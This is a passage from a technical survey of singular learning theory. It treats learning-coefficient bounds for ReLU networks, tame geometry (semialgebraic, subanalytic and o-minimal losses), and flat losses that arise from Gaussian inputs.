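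In a fully connected network, later weights can undo an invertible matrix from an earlier layer. A 3 × 3 convolution generally cannot undo another one. To pass an image on unchanged, the construction therefore holds all the relevant filter weights and biases of a surplus convolutional layer within 1/√n of their targets. If the teacher's last convolutional layer has H filters, every surplus layer adds

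H(9H + 1)/2

to the bound. A skip connection, which adds the input of a block of layers to the block's output, removes this cost. A surplus block can switch itself off while the skip connection carries the values forward, and the bound returns to half the number of the teacher's parameters.

They tested the bounds on 4 × 4 images in two classes. The teacher was a small trained network with two filters, and the students had four filters per layer. They sampled the posterior with Langevin dynamics, which adds random noise to gradient steps, and repeated the training ten times for each student. The table shows n times the average test error, with its standard error in brackets. The teacher has 26 parameters as counted in the bound, and each surplus layer without a skip connection adds 38 to that count, which raises the bound by 19.

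| Student | n × test error | Upper bound on λ | Half the student's parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base depth | 16.0 (1.9) | 13 | 25 |
| One surplus layer, no skip | 10.0 (0.9) | 32 | 99 |
| Two surplus layers, no skip | 58.4 (2.3) | 51 | 173 |
| One surplus layer, skip | 11.4 (2.3) | 13 | 99 |
| Two surplus layers, skip | 15.6 (1.2) | 13 | 173 |

With two surplus layers, the skip connection reduces the error almost fourfold, in line with the theory. But three of the five measurements exceed the theoretical upper bound by 1.6 to 3.2 standard errors. This does not refute the bound, which describes the exact posterior for large n. Nagayasu and Watanabe suspect that the sampler had not converged, which would also explain why, without a skip connection, one surplus layer gave a lower error than no surplus layers. The experiment therefore supports the ordering of the deepest networks better than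 it supports the numerical values.

### Lower bounds

Neither theorem includes a lower bound on the free energy, so neither gives an asymptotic expansion. They bound the sum of the expected generalization errors, but not the error at each sample size. The formula E[G_n] ≤ λ_ReLU/n + o(1/n) holds only if E[G_n] has an expansion, and both papers state this condition.

Haussler and Opper do have a lower bound, which replaces the Kullback-Leibler divergence with a Rényi divergence, a related measure of how much two distributions differ. For any γ > 0, the cumulative risk is at least

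−log ∫ exp(−n(1−α)I_α) φ(w) dw − γ

for every truth outside a set of prior probability at most e^(−γ). Here I_α is the Rényi divergence from the truth to p(·|w), for any chosen α between 0 and 1. *About adaptive coding on countable alphabets* (2012) gives a short proof of a version averaged over the prior, using only Fubini's theorem and Jensen's inequality.

When the inputs are bounded or non-negative, a typical prior gives positive probability to students whose surplus units are all dead. If γ is large enough, the exceptional set can contain only a small fraction of these students. With bounded inputs and weights, I_α also lies between two positive multiples of K. For most teachers drawn from these students, the expected free energy therefore stays within a constant of nS − log v(1/n), provided v follows a power law. The lower bound matches the volume of the near-optimal parameters, but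 it may not match λ_ReLU, which bounds that volume from only one side. The lower bound is also not guaranteed to hold for a particular teacher, such as relu(x), whose kink is at exactly zero.

In *Evidence bounds in singular models*, Bhattacharya, Pati and Plummer (2020) obtain upper and lower bounds by assuming that K is already a monomial. If the coordinates are independent under the prior, −log K is a sum of independent exponential random variables with rates (h_j + 1)/(2k_j). The smallest rate, λ, controls the tail of the sum, and m is the number of variables with that rate. This replaces Watanabe's complex analysis with elementary probability. The argument does not require even exponents. For example, if t is uniform on [0, 1], −log t³ is exponential with rate 1/3, which is the contribution of the cubic term in the merged ReLU pair.

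For the random part, they require the log likelihood ratio, centred and divided by √K, to have light tails and to be Lipschitz in the parameters. This is a weaker requirement than the d/2 + 1 derivatives they find in Watanabe's heuristic account, but a single ReLU unit and the merged pair both violate the Lipschitz condition.

Their paper also shows that a mean-field approximation, which treats all parameters as independent, recovers the λ log n term for a monomial K but can miss the log log n term. If the ReLU student has no surplus layers and the prior is independent across weights, a mean-field approximation can also achieve a penalty of λ_ReLU log n plus a constant. This is because the region in Nagayasu and Watanabe's proof is then a box, and the prior restricted to a box is still independent across weights.

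### Bounds at a fixed sample size, and gradient descent

Wang and Yang (2026), in *PAC-Bayes Bounds for Gibbs Posteriors via Singular Learning Theory*, turn the volume bound into a guarantee that holds with high probability at each sample size. They study Gibbs posteriors, which weight each parameter by exp(−ω × total loss on the data) times the prior. For a ReLU student and squared error, the posterior average of the squared distance from the teacher is, with probability at least 1 − δ, at most

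2/((1 − ωL/2)ωn) × [λ_ReLU log n + log(2/δ) + C₂]

Here λ_ReLU is half the number of the teacher's parameters, and L = 32B² + 4σ², where B bounds the size of the network's output and σ² is the noise variance. The bound B must hold for all inputs and all allowed weights, so in practice the inputs must be bounded.

The theorem requires ω < 2/L. With Gaussian noise, ordinary Bayesian learning has ω = 1/(2σ²), which always exceeds this limit. The guarantee therefore applies only when the likelihood is raised to a power below one, the same restriction that simplified the lower bound for the merged pair. The bound is also loose. With B = σ = 1, L is 36, and the factor in front of the bracket is at least 144/n. The bound decreases like (log n)/n, while the analytic theory gives λ/n for the averaged prediction of ordinary Bayesian learning. As in Nagayasu and Watanabe's theorem, the constant C₂ may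 depend on the student's size.

None of these results describes a network trained by gradient descent. The proofs show that parameters with dead surplus units and nearly linear surplus layers occupy enough prior volume to limit the free energy. They do not show that gradient descent, which starts from one parameter and follows the local slope, reaches this region. *Math for AI safety* (2026) lists as a central open question whether the geometry behind Watanabe's theory also predicts which solutions gradient descent selects.

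## ReLU networks on bounded inputs: semialgebraic and subanalytic losses

The bounds for deep networks needed only a lower bound on the volume function v(ε). If the inputs and weights are bounded and the input density is a polynomial on a cube or another region with flat faces, then v follows the same law as in the analytic theory, c ε^λ (log 1/ε)^(m−1) with a rational λ, even where K has no power series on the optimal set. The proof uses tame geometry, which studies sets and functions that may have corners and kinks but cannot oscillate infinitely often.

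### Semialgebraic, subanalytic, o-minimal

A semialgebraic set is a finite union of sets, each defined by finitely many polynomial equations and inequalities. A function is semialgebraic if its graph is a semialgebraic set. The graph of ReLU consists of the half-line y = 0, x < 0 and the half-line y = x, x ≥ 0, so ReLU is semialgebraic, as are |x| and max pooling. The sine function is not semialgebraic, because its graph meets the horizontal axis at infinitely many isolated points, and every semialgebraic subset of a line is a finite union of points and intervals.

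By the Tarski–Seidenberg theorem, the projection of a semialgebraic set onto some of its coordinates is also semialgebraic. For example, the circle x² + y² = 1 projects onto the interval −1 ≤ x ≤ 1. A point x lies in the projection when there exists a y such that (x, y) is in the set. Similarly, a deep network produces a given output from given weights and inputs when there exist hidden values that satisfy the equations of every layer. In a ReLU network these equations are semialgebraic, so the output is a semialgebraic function of the weights and inputs together. *Deep Learning as the Disciplined Construction of Tame Objects* (Bareilles, Gehret and colleagues, 2025) classifies ReLU and squared error as semialgebraic, and softplus, SiLU and the logistic loss as requiring the exponential function.

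If power series replace the polynomials, the sets are called semi-analytic, and their projections need not be semi-analytic. In William Osgood's 1929 example, the points (x, xy, xe^y) with x and y between 0 and 1 form a surface in three-dimensional space. This surface is the projection of a semi-analytic set in four dimensions, but no nonzero power series in three variables vanishes on it near the origin, so it is not semi-analytic. Geometers therefore call a bounded set subanalytic if it is the projection of a bounded semi-analytic set. Andrei Gabrielov proved in 1968 that the complement of a subanalytic set is also subanalytic. *On subanalytic geometry* (Valette, 2025) proves this result and surveys the theory.

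The sine function on a bounded interval is subanalytic, but sin(1/x) on the interval from 0 to 1 is not. In one variable, a subanalytic function f has a convergent Puiseux series on each side of every point, which is a power series in a fractional power of the distance t:

f(t) = Σ a_i t^(i/p)

Here p is a positive integer, and finitely many of the exponents may be negative. A subanalytic function can therefore behave like t^(3/2) or |t|³ near zero, but it cannot vanish faster than every power of t unless it is identically zero there.

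O-minimal structures generalise both classes. *Every Feedforward Neural Network Definable in an o-Minimal Structure* (Kratsios, Cousins and colleagues, 2026) defines such a structure as a collection of sets that contains all semialgebraic sets, is closed under unions, intersections, complements, products and projections, and whose only subsets of the line are finite unions of points and intervals. Sets in the collection are called definable. The set of integers is never definable, because it consists of infinitely many separate points. Some larger o-minimal structures contain the exponential function on the whole line, which Gaussian inputs require, but the volumes of their definable sets need not follow a power law.

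### The population loss of a ReLU network

Suppose a ReLU network of any depth has bounded weights and Gaussian noise of variance one, and can express the truth. Let the input density be a polynomial on a polytope (a bounded region with flat faces) and zero elsewhere.

For fixed weights, the hidden units divide this polytope into smaller ones, one or more for each pattern of active and inactive units. The faces are flat because each unit's input is a linear function of x plus a constant for a fixed pattern in the earlier layers. The true network divides the polytope further. On each small polytope, the output error is linear in x plus a constant, with coefficients that are polynomials in the weights.

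K is half the mean squared error, so it is a finite sum of integrals of polynomials over polytopes. Each polytope splits into simplices (triangles, tetrahedra and their higher-dimensional analogues). The integral of a polynomial over a simplex is, up to sign, a polynomial in the coordinates of its corners. Each corner solves a system of linear equations whose coefficients are polynomials in the weights, so its coordinates are ratios of polynomials. Finitely many polynomial inequalities in the weights determine which corners exist. K is therefore a ratio of polynomials on each of finitely many semialgebraic pieces, so it is semialgebraic.

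The single unit with fixed incoming weight had two such pieces, b²/4 − b³/6 and b²/4 − b³/12. A free incoming weight c brings in division. If x is uniform on [−1, 1], the true output is zero and the unit is relu(cx − b) with |b| < c, then the kink lies at b/c and

K = (c − b)³/(12c)

K is subanalytic whenever the density is analytic on the closed polytope, even if it is not a polynomial. A Gaussian truncated to a cube is one example. The integral over a simplex is then an analytic function of the corners, which are still semialgebraic functions of the weights. The same argument covers classification with softmax outputs, because the log loss is an analytic function of the logits, and bounded inputs and weights keep the logits bounded.

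### Integration adds only logarithms

The integral of a subanalytic function is not always subanalytic. For example, the integral of 1/x from 1 to t is log t, which has no Puiseux series at zero. The volumes of semialgebraic sets can also contain logarithms, as with the sublevel sets of K = a²b² in the unit square.

Subanalytic functions and their logarithms are enough to describe the finite volumes of slices of subanalytic sets. Let V(x) be the volume of the slice at x of a subanalytic set of pairs (x, y). Lion and Rolin (1998), in *Intégration des fonctions sous-analytiques et volumes des sous-ensembles sous-analytiques*, proved that the space of all x splits into finitely many pieces on which V is either infinite or a polynomial in subanalytic functions of x and their logarithms. The boundaries of these pieces may also involve logarithms. Comte, Lion and Rolin (2000), in *Nature log-analytique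 du volume des sous-analytiques*, proved that the set of x with finite volume is itself subanalytic, and that V has the same form there without pieces whose boundaries involve logarithms.

Cluckers and Miller (2009), in *Stability under integration of sums of products of real globally subanalytic functions*, extended these results to integrands that contain logarithms. They call polynomials in subanalytic functions and their logarithms constructible functions. They prove that integrating a constructible function over some of its variables gives another constructible function, so repeated integration introduces nothing worse than a logarithm. They knew of no other framework with this property. *Definability of the Integrability Locus in Polynomially Bounded o-Minimal Structures* (2025) extends the result about finite volumes to a wider family of structures, in which no function of one variable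 grows faster than every power. It covers where volumes are finite but does not give the logarithmic formula for their size.

With a single parameter, the formula becomes very concrete. Kaiser and Ruppert (2017), in *Asymptotics of parameterized exponential integrals given by Brownian motion*, state it as follows. For small ε > 0, a constructible function of ε equals

P₀(ε) + P₁(ε) log ε + ⋯ + P_J(ε) (log ε)^J

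where each P_j is a convergent Puiseux series.

### The volume function and the exponential integral

Let K be subanalytic and let the prior be uniform on a box W. The pairs (ε, w) with K(w) ≤ ε form a subanalytic set. The slice at ε contains the parameters with excess loss at most ε, so v(ε) is the volume of this slice divided by the volume of W. It therefore has the form above. As ε tends to zero, the term with the smallest power of ε dominates, and if several terms share that power, the one with the highest power of the logarithm does. Hence

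v(ε) ~ c ε^λ (log 1/ε)^(m−1)

with λ rational and m a positive integer. Since v never exceeds one, λ cannot be negative.

The multiplicity m is at most the number of parameters d. Kaiser and Ruppert note that integrating over one variable raises the power of the logarithm by at most one. The first integration does not raise it, because it only gives the total length of finitely many intervals with subanalytic endpoints. The remaining d − 1 integrations raise it by at most d − 1 in total.

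The analytic proof, as Pepin Lehalleur outlines it, reaches the volume through the zeta function. Here the volume comes first. The exponential integral follows from it through integration by parts and the substitution s = nε:

∫ exp(−nK(w)) φ(w) dw = ∫ e^(−s) v(s/n) ds

where s runs from zero to infinity. Inserting the power law for v gives

∫ exp(−nK(w)) φ(w) dw ~ c Γ(λ + 1) n^(−λ) (log n)^(m−1)

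where Γ is the gamma function, which extends the factorial to fractions. Minus the logarithm of this integral is λ log n − (m−1) log log n plus a constant, exactly as in the analytic case.

The series for v converges for small ε, but the resulting series for the integral in powers of 1/n usually diverges, because each term ε^(k/q) acquires a factor Γ(k/q + 1), which grows like a factorial. Its first few terms still approximate the integral well. Kaiser and Ruppert found similar behaviour for Gaussian integrals over subanalytic sets, which give the probability that a Brownian motion lies in the set at a given time. These integrals have an expansion in fractional powers and logarithms of time that does not converge in general.

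### Input densities that put a logarithm into K

The argument requires K itself to be subanalytic. But K is an integral over the inputs, and integrating against a semialgebraic input density can introduce a logarithm into K, even before we compute any volume.

Draw x₂ uniformly from [0, 1], and then draw x₁ uniformly from [0, x₂]. The joint density is 1/x₂ on a triangle. It is semialgebraic, but it has no power series at the corner where x₂ = 0. The first coordinate alone has density log(1/x₁). Let the true output be zero and let the network be the single unit relu(b − x₁), with b between 0 and 1. Then

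K(b) = ½ ∫ (b − x)² log(1/x) dx = b³ [(1/6) log(1/b) + 11/36]

where x runs from 0 to b. Under a uniform prior on b, solving K(b) = ε for small ε gives

v(ε) ~ (18ε / log(1/ε))^(1/3)

The exponent λ is still 1/3, but the logarithm appears to the power −1/3, which no positive integer m produces. In the exponential integral, the log log n term now raises the penalty instead of lowering it, giving a total of (1/3) log n + (1/3) log log n plus a constant. The integration theorems still imply that K is constructible, but the set where a constructible function is at most ε need not be subanalytic, so the theorems do not apply a second time.

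A network that multiplies its inputs can have the same loss even when the inputs have an ordinary density. If x₁ and x₂ are independent and uniform on [0, 1], their product has density log(1/x), so relu(b − x₁x₂) has exactly the K above. Attention layers and gated units perform such multiplications, which bend the boundaries between activation regions. The argument with simplices applies only when those boundaries are flat.

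| Network and inputs | Excess loss K | Volume function |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU, squared error, polynomial density on a polytope | Semialgebraic | c ε^λ (log 1/ε)^(m−1), λ rational, m a positive integer |
| ReLU, squared error or softmax, density analytic on the closed polytope | Subanalytic | The same law |
| ReLU with a singular density, or ReLU after a multiplication | Constructible, may contain logarithms | The logarithm can have a negative fractional power |

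### Cells and fractional powers

The power law has a mechanism that one can follow step by step, and it rests on the preparation theorem. Adam Parusiński proved this theorem in 1994 with Hironaka's techniques, and Lion and Rolin later gave a proof closer to the classical construction of Puiseux series. Write the parameters as (x, y), with y the last coordinate. The theorem cuts the parameter set into finitely many cells, on each of which

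K(x, y) = A(x) |y − θ(x)|^r U(x, y)

The exponent r is rational, A and θ are subanalytic functions of the other coordinates, and U is a unit, meaning here that it stays between two positive constants.

We now replace y by the distance z = |y − θ(x)|, which leaves volumes unchanged. On the cell, z runs between two limits that are also subanalytic functions of x. We apply the theorem to A and these limits together, with the next coordinate in place of y, and continue until no coordinates remain. On each cell, K is then a constant times a unit times a product of rational powers of the new coordinates. The unit changes the volume by at most a constant factor, so it affects neither λ nor m.

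A substitution of powers turns the fractional or odd exponents into even integers. The merged ReLU pair supplies an example. Near an endpoint of the segment of merged points, its excess loss contains the term

K = a²|t|³

For t ≥ 0, the substitution t = τ² turns the term into the analytic monomial a²τ⁶, with Jacobian 2τ. By the usual rule for monomials, τ gives (1 + 1)/6 = 1/3 and a gives (0 + 1)/2 = 1/2. The smaller value is λ = 1/3, with m = 1. For t ≤ 0, the substitution t = −τ² gives the same result.

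Direct integration confirms it. Under a uniform prior on [−1, 1]²,

v(ε) = 3ε^(1/3) − 2ε^(1/2)

so both candidate values appear as exponents, and the smaller one dominates. The exponential integral is about 2.68n^(−1/3) − 1.77n^(−1/2). At n = 1,000,000 the two terms are 0.0268 and 0.0018.

The boundary of a cell can also affect λ. Lin (2010), in *Ideal-Theoretic Strategies for Asymptotic Approximation of Marginal Likelihood Integrals*, shows this with the function xy² on two triangles that meet at the origin. λ is 2/3 on the triangle where 0 ≤ x ≤ y and 1/2 on the one where 0 ≤ y ≤ x. The monomial rule alone would give 1/2 on both.

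We can explain the difference using logarithmic coordinates p and q, where x = ε^p and y = ε^q. The condition xy² ≤ ε becomes p + 2q ≥ 1, and the region around a given (p, q) has volume of order ε^(p+q), so the smallest possible p + q determines λ. On the first triangle, x ≤ y means p ≥ q, and the minimum is at p = q = 1/3. On the second, q ≥ p, and the minimum is at p = 0, q = 1/2.

The same calculation works for every cell that preparation produces. The condition K ≤ ε and the limits of the cell become linear inequalities with rational coefficients, and λ is the minimum of a linear function subject to them. If a cell is so thin that a coordinate hardly varies across it, K hardly depends on that coordinate, and the width of the cell contributes another monomial to the volume. The minimum is always rational, and the multiplicity m is one more than the dimension of the set where it occurs.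 For K = a²b², the condition is 2p + 2q ≥ 1, and every point of the edge p + q = 1/2 minimises p + q, so m = 2.

In principle, this procedure gives λ and m for any network in the first two rows of the table, but the number of cells makes it hard to carry out. Lin remarked that existing programs for resolving singularities could not solve his statistical problems, even though these involved only polynomials. Comparison with a simple function, such as u² + s² + |t|³ for the merged pair, remains more useful for ReLU networks.

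### What changes from the analytic case

With one parameter and an interior minimum, λ can be any positive rational number for a subanalytic loss, because |t|^r has λ = 1/r. An analytic loss allows only 1/2, 1/4, 1/6 and so on. The irrational values of λ in the dead-unit example require an input density with an irrational power, which isn't subanalytic. Lion and Rolin state that their results have variants for sets built with arbitrary real powers, so even then the volumes are combinations of powers and logarithms.

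When a loss has several parameters, λ alone is not enough to tell whether it is analytic. The merged pair has λ = 4/3, and so does the polynomial u² + s² + (p² + q²)³, which also has four parameters.

The coefficient λ can now be zero, which happens exactly when the optimal set has positive volume. A subanalytic set with positive volume contains a small ball, so when λ = 0, some optimal parameter can move a little in every direction without changing the network's predictions. For example, this happens with a dead unit when the true output is zero.

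The upper bound λ ≤ d/2 from the analytic theory still holds for these networks. Near an optimal parameter w₀, the network's output changes by at most a constant times the distance from w₀, so K is at most a constant times the squared distance. A general subanalytic function can violate the bound. For example, |t|, which has a sharper minimum than any squared error from a ReLU network, has λ = 1, while d/2 = 1/2.

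A lower bound on λ also holds without analyticity. *Singularity-Induced Local Complexity for High-Dimensional Learning Models* proves, for analytic losses, that the matrix of second derivatives at a local minimum has rank at most twice the local learning coefficient. The proof uses a lemma from singularity theory to separate the quadratic directions from the rest, but the bound only requires K to have two continuous derivatives near the minimum. If the rank is r, K curves upwards at a rate bounded away from zero in r directions throughout a small neighbourhood. On any slice parallel to those directions, the points with K ≤ ε then lie within a distance of order √ε of each other. The volume of the region where K ≤ ε is therefore at most a constant times ε^(r/2), which gives λ ≥ r/2. At a merged point with both weights positive, the rank is 2, so the bound is 1, while the true value is 4/3.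 The argument doesn't automatically cover parameters where a unit's incoming weights are all zero, because K may lack continuous second derivatives there.

### The missing statistical half

The volume function describes the average loss K, while the posterior depends on the random loss K_n. Some of the gap closes with arguments from the earlier cases. The Jensen inequality behind the bounds for deep networks now gives

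E[F_n] ≤ nS + λ log n − (m−1) log log n + C

for every realizable ReLU regression network in the first two rows of the table. Here λ is the network's actual learning coefficient, not the bound λ_ReLU.

For learners who raise the likelihood to a power β strictly between 0 and 1, there is a matching lower bound. The argument for the merged pair carries over, because only its final volume calculation was specific to that pair. With the general power law in its place,

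−log ∫ Π (p(X_i|w)/p₀(X_i))^β φ(w) dw = λ log n − (m−1) log log n + O_p(1)

where the product runs over the n data points. For these learners, both logarithmic terms of Watanabe's formula are therefore correct for the whole class of networks, not only for the two-unit example.

Ordinary Bayesian learning has β = 1, where the lower bound is uninformative. Watanabe's approach requires the standard form, which the merged pair lacks even though its K is semialgebraic. Tame geometry constrains K as a function of finitely many weights, but the log likelihood ratio is a map from the weights into an infinite-dimensional space of functions, and tame geometry does not make that map analytic.

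Tameness does have direct statistical consequences of another kind. Kratsios and colleagues prove that every fixed feedforward architecture with definable layers has finite sample complexity, even if its weights are unbounded. For regression with a definable loss between 0 and 1, the average loss on N data points is within ε of the expected loss for all weights at once, with probability at least 1 − δ, provided that

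N ≥ C (M log²(M/ε) + log(1/δ))/ε²

The constant M depends on the architecture and the loss but not on the data distribution, so the guaranteed error shrinks roughly like 1/√N. By contrast, Watanabe's generalization error for a realizable truth is λ/n, where λ depends on the truth. Kratsios and colleagues describe finite sample complexity as too coarse to distinguish between standard architectures.

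As of late 2026, no published paper appears to extend Watanabe's full theorem to subanalytic losses, the extension that Pepin Lehalleur suggested. Recent statements of the theorem still assume analyticity. *Math for AI safety* requires real analyticity and a mild bound on the variance, and Troiani and Murfet require an analytic log density ratio. Nagayasu and Watanabe's upper bound is still the closest published result for ReLU networks. A full proof would have to control the noise at β = 1 on every cell, including cells where f/√K has no limit on the optimal set.

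## Gaussian inputs and exponentials: losses with no rational learning coefficient

The power law for ReLU networks on bounded inputs relies on subanalytic functions having rational exponents and being unable to vanish faster than every power unless they vanish identically. With a Gaussian input, the loss can vanish faster than every power, because the probability that the input exceeds 1/w shrinks like exp(−1/(2w²)) as w goes to zero. The loss may still be definable in a larger o-minimal structure, in which case it cannot oscillate infinitely often. For a loss with one parameter, definability guarantees that the volume function has an exponent, but that exponent can be irrational, zero or infinite.

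### What definability guarantees with one parameter

Suppose K is a definable function of one parameter w, and the prior on w is uniform on [−1, 1]. The set where K(w) ≤ ε is a finite union of intervals and points, and its endpoints are definable functions of ε. The volume function v(ε) is half the total length of these intervals, so v is definable too.

Chris Miller proved that in any o-minimal structure, either no definable function outgrows every power or the exponential function is definable, a result that Bareilles and colleagues restate. Structures of the first kind are called polynomially bounded, and in them v(ε) ~ cε^λ, where λ is one of the powers definable in the structure. In structures of the second kind, log v(ε)/log ε is definable. Definable functions have one-sided limits, so this ratio tends to some λ between zero and infinity, although v may be far from a multiple of ε^λ.

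The loss |w|^√2 belongs to the polynomially bounded structure that adds all fixed real powers to the semialgebraic sets. Its volume function is proportional to ε^(1/√2), so λ = 1/√2 ≈ 0.707, which is irrational. A network can produce this loss with the fractional ReLU, one of the activations listed by Bareilles and colleagues, which equals z^(1−α)/Γ(2−α) for positive z. If α = 1 − 1/√2, the inputs x lie between 0 and 1, the true output is zero, and a single weight w ≥ 0 multiplies the input, then the network's output is proportional to (wx)^(1/√2) and K is a constant times w^√2.

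The loss exp(−1/|w|) needs the exponential function. It is zero only at w = 0, and it is at most ε when |w| ≤ 1/log(1/ε). Hence, for small ε,

v(ε) = 1/log(1/ε)

The exponent λ is zero even though the optimal set is a single point, whereas for subanalytic losses λ = 0 implies that the optimal set has positive volume. The penalty in the free energy is −log v(1/n) = log log n, up to a constant. At a million data points, log log n is 2.6, compared with a penalty of 6.9 for a regular model with one parameter. Squaring the number of data points raises log log n by only log 2.

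A change of parameter explains the small penalty. When the true output is zero, a model with constant output θ = √2 exp(−1/(2|w|)) and unit Gaussian noise has exactly this loss. In terms of θ the loss is the ordinary θ²/2, but the uniform prior on w becomes a density on θ that grows like 1/(θ log²θ) near zero. This prior already puts so much mass near the true value θ = 0 that little remains to be learned from the data.

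At the other extreme, K = 1/(1 + log(1/|w|)) tends to zero so slowly that v(ε) = exp(1 − 1/ε). Here λ is infinite, and the penalty grows like 2√n instead of log n. No ReLU network with bounded weights and inputs of finite mean square can have such a loss, because the earlier argument that λ ≤ d/2 still applies.

### Losses outside every o-minimal structure

Without definability the limits can disappear. The loss

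K(w) = w²(2 + sin log|w|)

lies between w² and 3w², so v(ε) still shrinks like √ε. But v(ε)/√ε never settles down. It moves between 0.58 and 1, completing one cycle each time ε shrinks by a factor of e^(4π), or about 287,000. The penalty is ½ log n plus a term that keeps oscillating between 0 and 0.55. This leaves the coefficient of log n intact and affects only the bounded term.

A slower oscillation inside the exponent does more damage. For small w, let

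K(w) = |w|^(2 + ½ sin log log(1/|w|))

Because the power of |w| varies between 1.5 and 2.5, log v(ε)/log ε varies between 0.4 and about 0.67. It has no limit, so no learning coefficient exists. An experiment would still appear to show a stable coefficient of about 0.4. Ignoring constant factors in v, the ratio stays between 0.40 and 0.42 as n goes from a thousand to a billion, and it first reaches 0.67 when n is above 10⁷².

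### A unit that Gaussian inputs rarely activate

Flat functions, which vanish faster than every power, also arise in ordinary networks. Let x be a standard Gaussian, let the true output be zero, and let the network be the single unit relu(wx − 1). At w = 0 the unit is off for every input. For any other w it is active on some inputs, but only on those more than T = 1/|w| standard deviations from zero, on one side. Write g for the Gaussian density and Q(T) for the probability that x exceeds T. Integrating the squared output gives

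K(w) = ½[(1 + w²)Q(T) − |w|g(T)]

and for small w

K(w) ≈ |w|⁵ exp(−1/(2w²))/√(2π)

The factor |w|⁵ shifts log(1/K) by a multiple of log(1/|w|), which is negligible next to 1/(2w²). Under a uniform prior on [−1, 1],

v(ε) ~ 1/√(2 log(1/ε))

and the penalty is ½ log log n plus a constant. The exact formula for K shows how slowly the posterior narrows. K reaches one millionth at |w| = 0.28 and one trillionth at |w| = 0.17. Between a million and a trillion data points, the penalty −log v(1/n) therefore rises from 1.26 to 1.78. For a loss of w² it would rise by 6.9.

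Cutting off the Gaussian at six standard deviations would make the unit output exactly zero on every input when |w| ≤ 1/6. The optimal set would then have positive volume and the penalty would stop growing, but the difference would appear only beyond about a trillion data points.

With heavier tails, the coefficient is positive again. If the density of x falls off like |x|^(−ν−1), as in Student's t distribution with ν degrees of freedom, the same integral gives K of order |w|^ν, so λ = 1/ν. When the input has a finite mean square, ν > 2, so λ can take any value strictly between 0 and 1/2, including irrational ones.

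The flatness depends on the bias. Kaiser and Ruppert study the probability that a Brownian motion starting at zero lies in a fixed set at time t, which for t = w² is the probability that wx lies in that set. In one dimension, they expand this probability for small t and find that every term vanishes if and only if the origin is outside the closure of the set's interior. The unit relu(wx − 1) is active when wx > 1, and the closure of this interval excludes the origin, so every term vanishes for the probability that the unit is active. Without the bias, the unit is active when wx > 0, and K is w²/4.

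The statistical results are much the same as for two merged ReLU units. Dividing the unit's output by its root mean square gives a tall bump that moves out to infinity as w shrinks. The normalized output therefore has no limit in L², and Watanabe's standard form fails. Jensen's inequality still gives an upper bound of ½ log log n plus a constant on the expected penalty. The matching lower bound also carries over when the likelihood is raised to a power β between 0 and 1, because the output is small on most of the inputs that activate the unit, but it remains unproved at β = 1. The upper bound implies that the expected generalization errors over the first n predictions total at most ½ log log n plus a constant, so if n times the expected error converges, its limit must be zero.

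### Surplus units in the first hidden layer

This calculation improves the known bound for a deep ReLU student that is larger than its teacher. When inputs are unbounded, Nagayasu and Watanabe keep the outgoing weights small, which adds ½H₃* log n to their bound for each surplus unit in the first hidden layer, where H₃* is the number of working units in the next layer. For Gaussian inputs, one can shrink the incoming weights instead. Deriving the resulting bound takes only one change to their construction, but no published theorem appears to state it.

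Let the M inputs be independent standard Gaussians. Give a surplus unit incoming weights w, a bias b between −2 and −1, and any bounded outgoing weights. Its total input has standard deviation ‖w‖, so the unit is active only when a standard Gaussian exceeds T = |b|/‖w‖. The mean square of its output is at most

2‖w‖² g(T)/T³

If ‖w‖ ≤ 1/√(2 log n), then T² ≥ 2 log n and g(T) is at most 1/(n√(2π)). The mean square is therefore below 1/n. Later layers multiply this error by at most a constant, so K remains at most a constant times 1/n. The allowed incoming weights fill a ball whose volume is proportional to (log n)^(−M/2). If the teacher has d* parameters and the student has H₂ − H₂* surplus units in its first hidden layer, then

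E[F_n] ≤ nS + ½d* log n + ½M(H₂ − H₂*) log log n + C

The coefficient of log n is now half the number of parameters in the teacher, as it is for bounded inputs. For the earlier teacher with 10 inputs and 91 parameters, and a student with two hidden layers of 1,000 units, the coefficient falls from 2,533 to 45.5, but the bound gains a term of 4,975 log log n.

We can check this exchange at a finite sample size, n = 1,000,000, with weights uniform on [−1, 1] and biases uniform on [−2, 2]. The ball has radius 0.19, and the mean square of the unit's output is at most 2 × 10⁻¹⁰, far below the required 10⁻⁶. Restricting the ten incoming weights and the bias of one surplus unit adds 24.0 to the bound. Restricting its five outgoing weights to within 1/1000 of zero instead adds 34.5. At n = 10¹², these become 27.4 and 69.1.

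With many inputs, shrinking the incoming weights instead of the outgoing ones no longer improves the bound at realistic sample sizes, because every incoming weight has to shrink. For 784 inputs and 10 working units in the next layer, ½M log log n drops below ½H₃* log n only when n exceeds about 10²¹⁰. For smaller n, keeping the outgoing weights small gives the better bound.

### Which networks are definable

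The activation function and the loss on each data point determine which o-minimal structure contains a network. Bareilles and colleagues classify each common choice by the smallest of three nested structures that contains it.

| Structure | Activations | Losses |
|---|---|---|
| Semialgebraic sets | ReLU, softsign | Squared error, absolute deviation, hinge, Huber |
| With the exponential function | Logistic, tanh, softplus, SiLU, Mish, ELU | Logistic, binary cross-entropy |
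| With solutions of Pfaffian equations | GELU, arctan | |

Pfaffian equations are first-order differential equations that give every partial derivative of a function in terms of its variables and value. Handling GELU requires them because it contains the Gaussian error function.

Bareilles and colleagues also checked a survey of 400 activation functions. They estimate that about 89 percent are definable in one of the standard structures, while another 5 percent use fractional derivatives, whose status is less clear. The remaining 6 percent contain sine or cosine on the whole line, which are not definable in any o-minimal structure. All parts of a network must also be definable in the same structure, because no largest o-minimal structure exists. Le Gal constructed an o-minimal structure that stops being o-minimal when combined with the subanalytic sets.

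The learning coefficient depends less on an activation's position in the table than on the range of its argument. Tanh, GELU and even sine are subanalytic on a bounded interval, so the earlier theory covers their networks when inputs and weights are bounded. When inputs or weights are unbounded, the exponential function is unavoidable.

### Integrals of exponentials

A definable network need not have a definable K, because K is an integral over the inputs. Computing the volume function requires integrating again, over the parameters. Integrating subanalytic functions introduces only logarithms, but in the larger structure that also contains the exponential function, integration can produce functions outside the structure. Opris (2022), in *Global Complexification of Real Analytic Restricted Log-Exp-Analytic Functions*, recalls a theorem of van den Dries, Macintyre and Marker that the antiderivative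 of exp(−v²) is one such function. The loss of relu(wx − 1) also lies outside the structure, since one could recover the error function from K.

A larger structure solves the problem when integrating over a single variable. Speissegger proves in *The Pfaffian closure of an o-minimal structure* that adding the solutions of Pfaffian equations to any o-minimal structure on the real numbers gives another o-minimal structure. These solutions include antiderivatives. Kaiser and Ruppert deduce that the probability that a one-dimensional Gaussian variable lands in a definable set is a definable function of the mean, the variance and the set's parameters.

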